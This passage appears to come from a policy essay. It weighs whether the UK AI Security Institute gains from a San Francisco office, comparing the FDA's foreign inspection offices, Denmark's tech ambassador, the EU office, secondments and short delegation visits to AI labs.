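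It is less clear that unannounced inspections require staff who live in the country. The FDA began a trial of them in March 2022 and had started 94 in India and 16 in China by May 2024. It expected specialists based in the United States to carry out most of them. RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* reports a further rise since then. An agency can apparently get much of the benefit without a resident team if it is willing to pay for the trips and stop asking factories to help book hotels.

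Host governments also caused trouble. Indian officials complained that the FDA was inspecting factories without the Indian observers it had agreed to in 2014, and the FDA denied this, according to FDAnews' *India Not Getting Advance Notice of Inspections, Officials Charge*. New Chinese visa procedures and espionage laws slowed the trial of unannounced inspections.

The FDA still cannot say what its overseas offices have achieved. An earlier attempt at short-notice inspections in India ended in August 2015 partly because the FDA had set no proper criteria for judging it. In 2010 and again in 2016, GAO asked for measures of the offices' results. In December 2025, 17 years after the first office opened, the FDA replied that its plan was on hold until the administration had settled its foreign policy priorities.

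### What each office had to offer

The three offices had very different things to bargain with. The last row of the table adds AISI's plan for comparison.

| Office | Market behind it | Power over companies | Staff's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, from 2017 | 6 million people | None of its own | Diplomacy |
| EU, from 2022 | 450 million people | Large fines, decided in Brussels | EU digital law |
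| FDA, from 2008 | The American drug market | Can stop imports at the border | Factory inspection |
| AISI, planned in 2024 | 69 million people | None | Testing AI models |

Factories in India and China let in FDA inspectors, including those who flew in from Maryland, because the FDA could otherwise keep the factories' drugs out of the United States. Klynge had an ambassador's rank and an office near the companies, but it still took him a long time to get serious meetings with some of them. In these cases, a company's willingness to talk seems to have depended much more on what the official could offer or withhold than on where the official was based.

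AISI's San Francisco office would have had an influence over companies somewhere between that of Denmark's office and the FDA's. AISI has no more power than Klynge had, but unlike a diplomat, it can find dangerous faults in the labs' models before anyone else does. An engineer at OpenAI has a reason to answer an email from the tester who broke the company's latest safeguard. That would probably have made AISI's first year in San Francisco easier than Klynge's in Palo Alto. But AISI can provide the same service from London, so this is only weak support for moving the testers.

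### Secondments and visits

Secondments would spare AISI the cost of separate premises. Its agreements with the American and Canadian institutes already allow for them, and its May 2026 memorandum with Australia also made staff exchanges possible, according to ADS. It is unclear how many people have moved under these arrangements. The FDA's equivalent is a temporary posting of up to 120 days, which it has used to cover gaps in China and India. In four months, an AISI tester could work through a major model release alongside American colleagues, and someone with a family in London might agree to go for that long.

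Even a short visit can give a delegation access to leading AI companies. In October 2026 a group from Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. Drawing on reporting by Politico, Maxwell (2026) writes in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that the group also met technology companies in New York and Washington and appeared at an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did.

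Concordia managed this with no office in the city, no legal power and no government rank, in the autumn when the United States and nine allies were preparing an agreement to secure the AI supply chain against China. It had information that OpenAI's researchers wanted and could not easily get elsewhere. Not being a government probably helped, since a Chinese official would have found it harder to get a meeting. But the visitors reportedly provided most of the information, and there is no sign that Concordia saw an unreleased model or anything else confidential. A visit like this is useful for exchanging views on risk but is a poor way to check what a company is doing.

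A head of government with something to sell can get access to companies' most senior people at once. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, hosted an AI summit in San Francisco in July 2026 that brought the heads of Samsung, SK and Hyundai together with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Sam Altman, as Chanlett-Avery and Lee describe. AI labs need memory chips, and South Korea makes a large share of them. South Korea's presidential office said the companies had agreed to pursue joint projects, including a semiconductor partnership worth $950 billion. The meeting was about investment, so it doesn't show that the chief executives would agree to testing.

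A short visit can be hard to extend if inspectors find something odd on the last day. Investigators from the FDA's travelling team told GAO that they had little freedom to extend an inspection, because they made their visits back to back on three-week trips that could cover three countries. AISI could avoid this problem by leaving spare days in each trip or by following up over video, neither of which is expensive.

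### Where the comparison with AI testing breaks down

The FDA's offices abroad were most clearly useful for inspecting factories. Inspectors have to visit in person, and those who live nearby can arrive without warning. AISI can test models from London, so the strongest argument for the FDA's offices hardly applies to that work.

It applies better to the parts of a lab's work that do resemble a factory, such as how it guards its models, whether its monitoring covers all internal use, and whether staff follow the company's published procedures. Those are easy to tidy up before a planned visit. An FDA investigator can arrive with half an hour's notice because a factory that refuses entry may lose the American market, but Anthropic could turn away an AISI official who did the same. Britain would need a law or a contract giving it the right to make such visits before it was worth stationing someone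 nearby to make them.

FDA investigators also check factories against detailed written manufacturing rules, and AI has no agreed equivalent. Two competent testers can disagree about whether a lab's safeguards are good enough, which makes it harder to judge whether an office helped. The FDA had 2,763 foreign drug factories to oversee in January 2024, while AISI deals with a handful of labs, most of them in one region, and could visit them all on a single trip.

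The staffing figures probably make an office in San Francisco look harder to run than it would be. Few British testers would object to California the way American inspectors objected to Beijing during the lockdowns, and language would not be a problem. AISI also hoped to hire locally, whereas the FDA sent people from home. But AISI would face the same shortage of experienced people. Every investigator the FDA posted to Delhi left a gap in a team in the United States, and AISI would leave one in London if it sent a senior tester to run the San Francisco office.

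The biggest difference is the balance of power. India and China want to sell drugs to Americans, so they accept American inspectors even when they resent them. The United States does not need British approval to sell AI models, and in 2026 it twice cut British testers off from models they wanted to examine.
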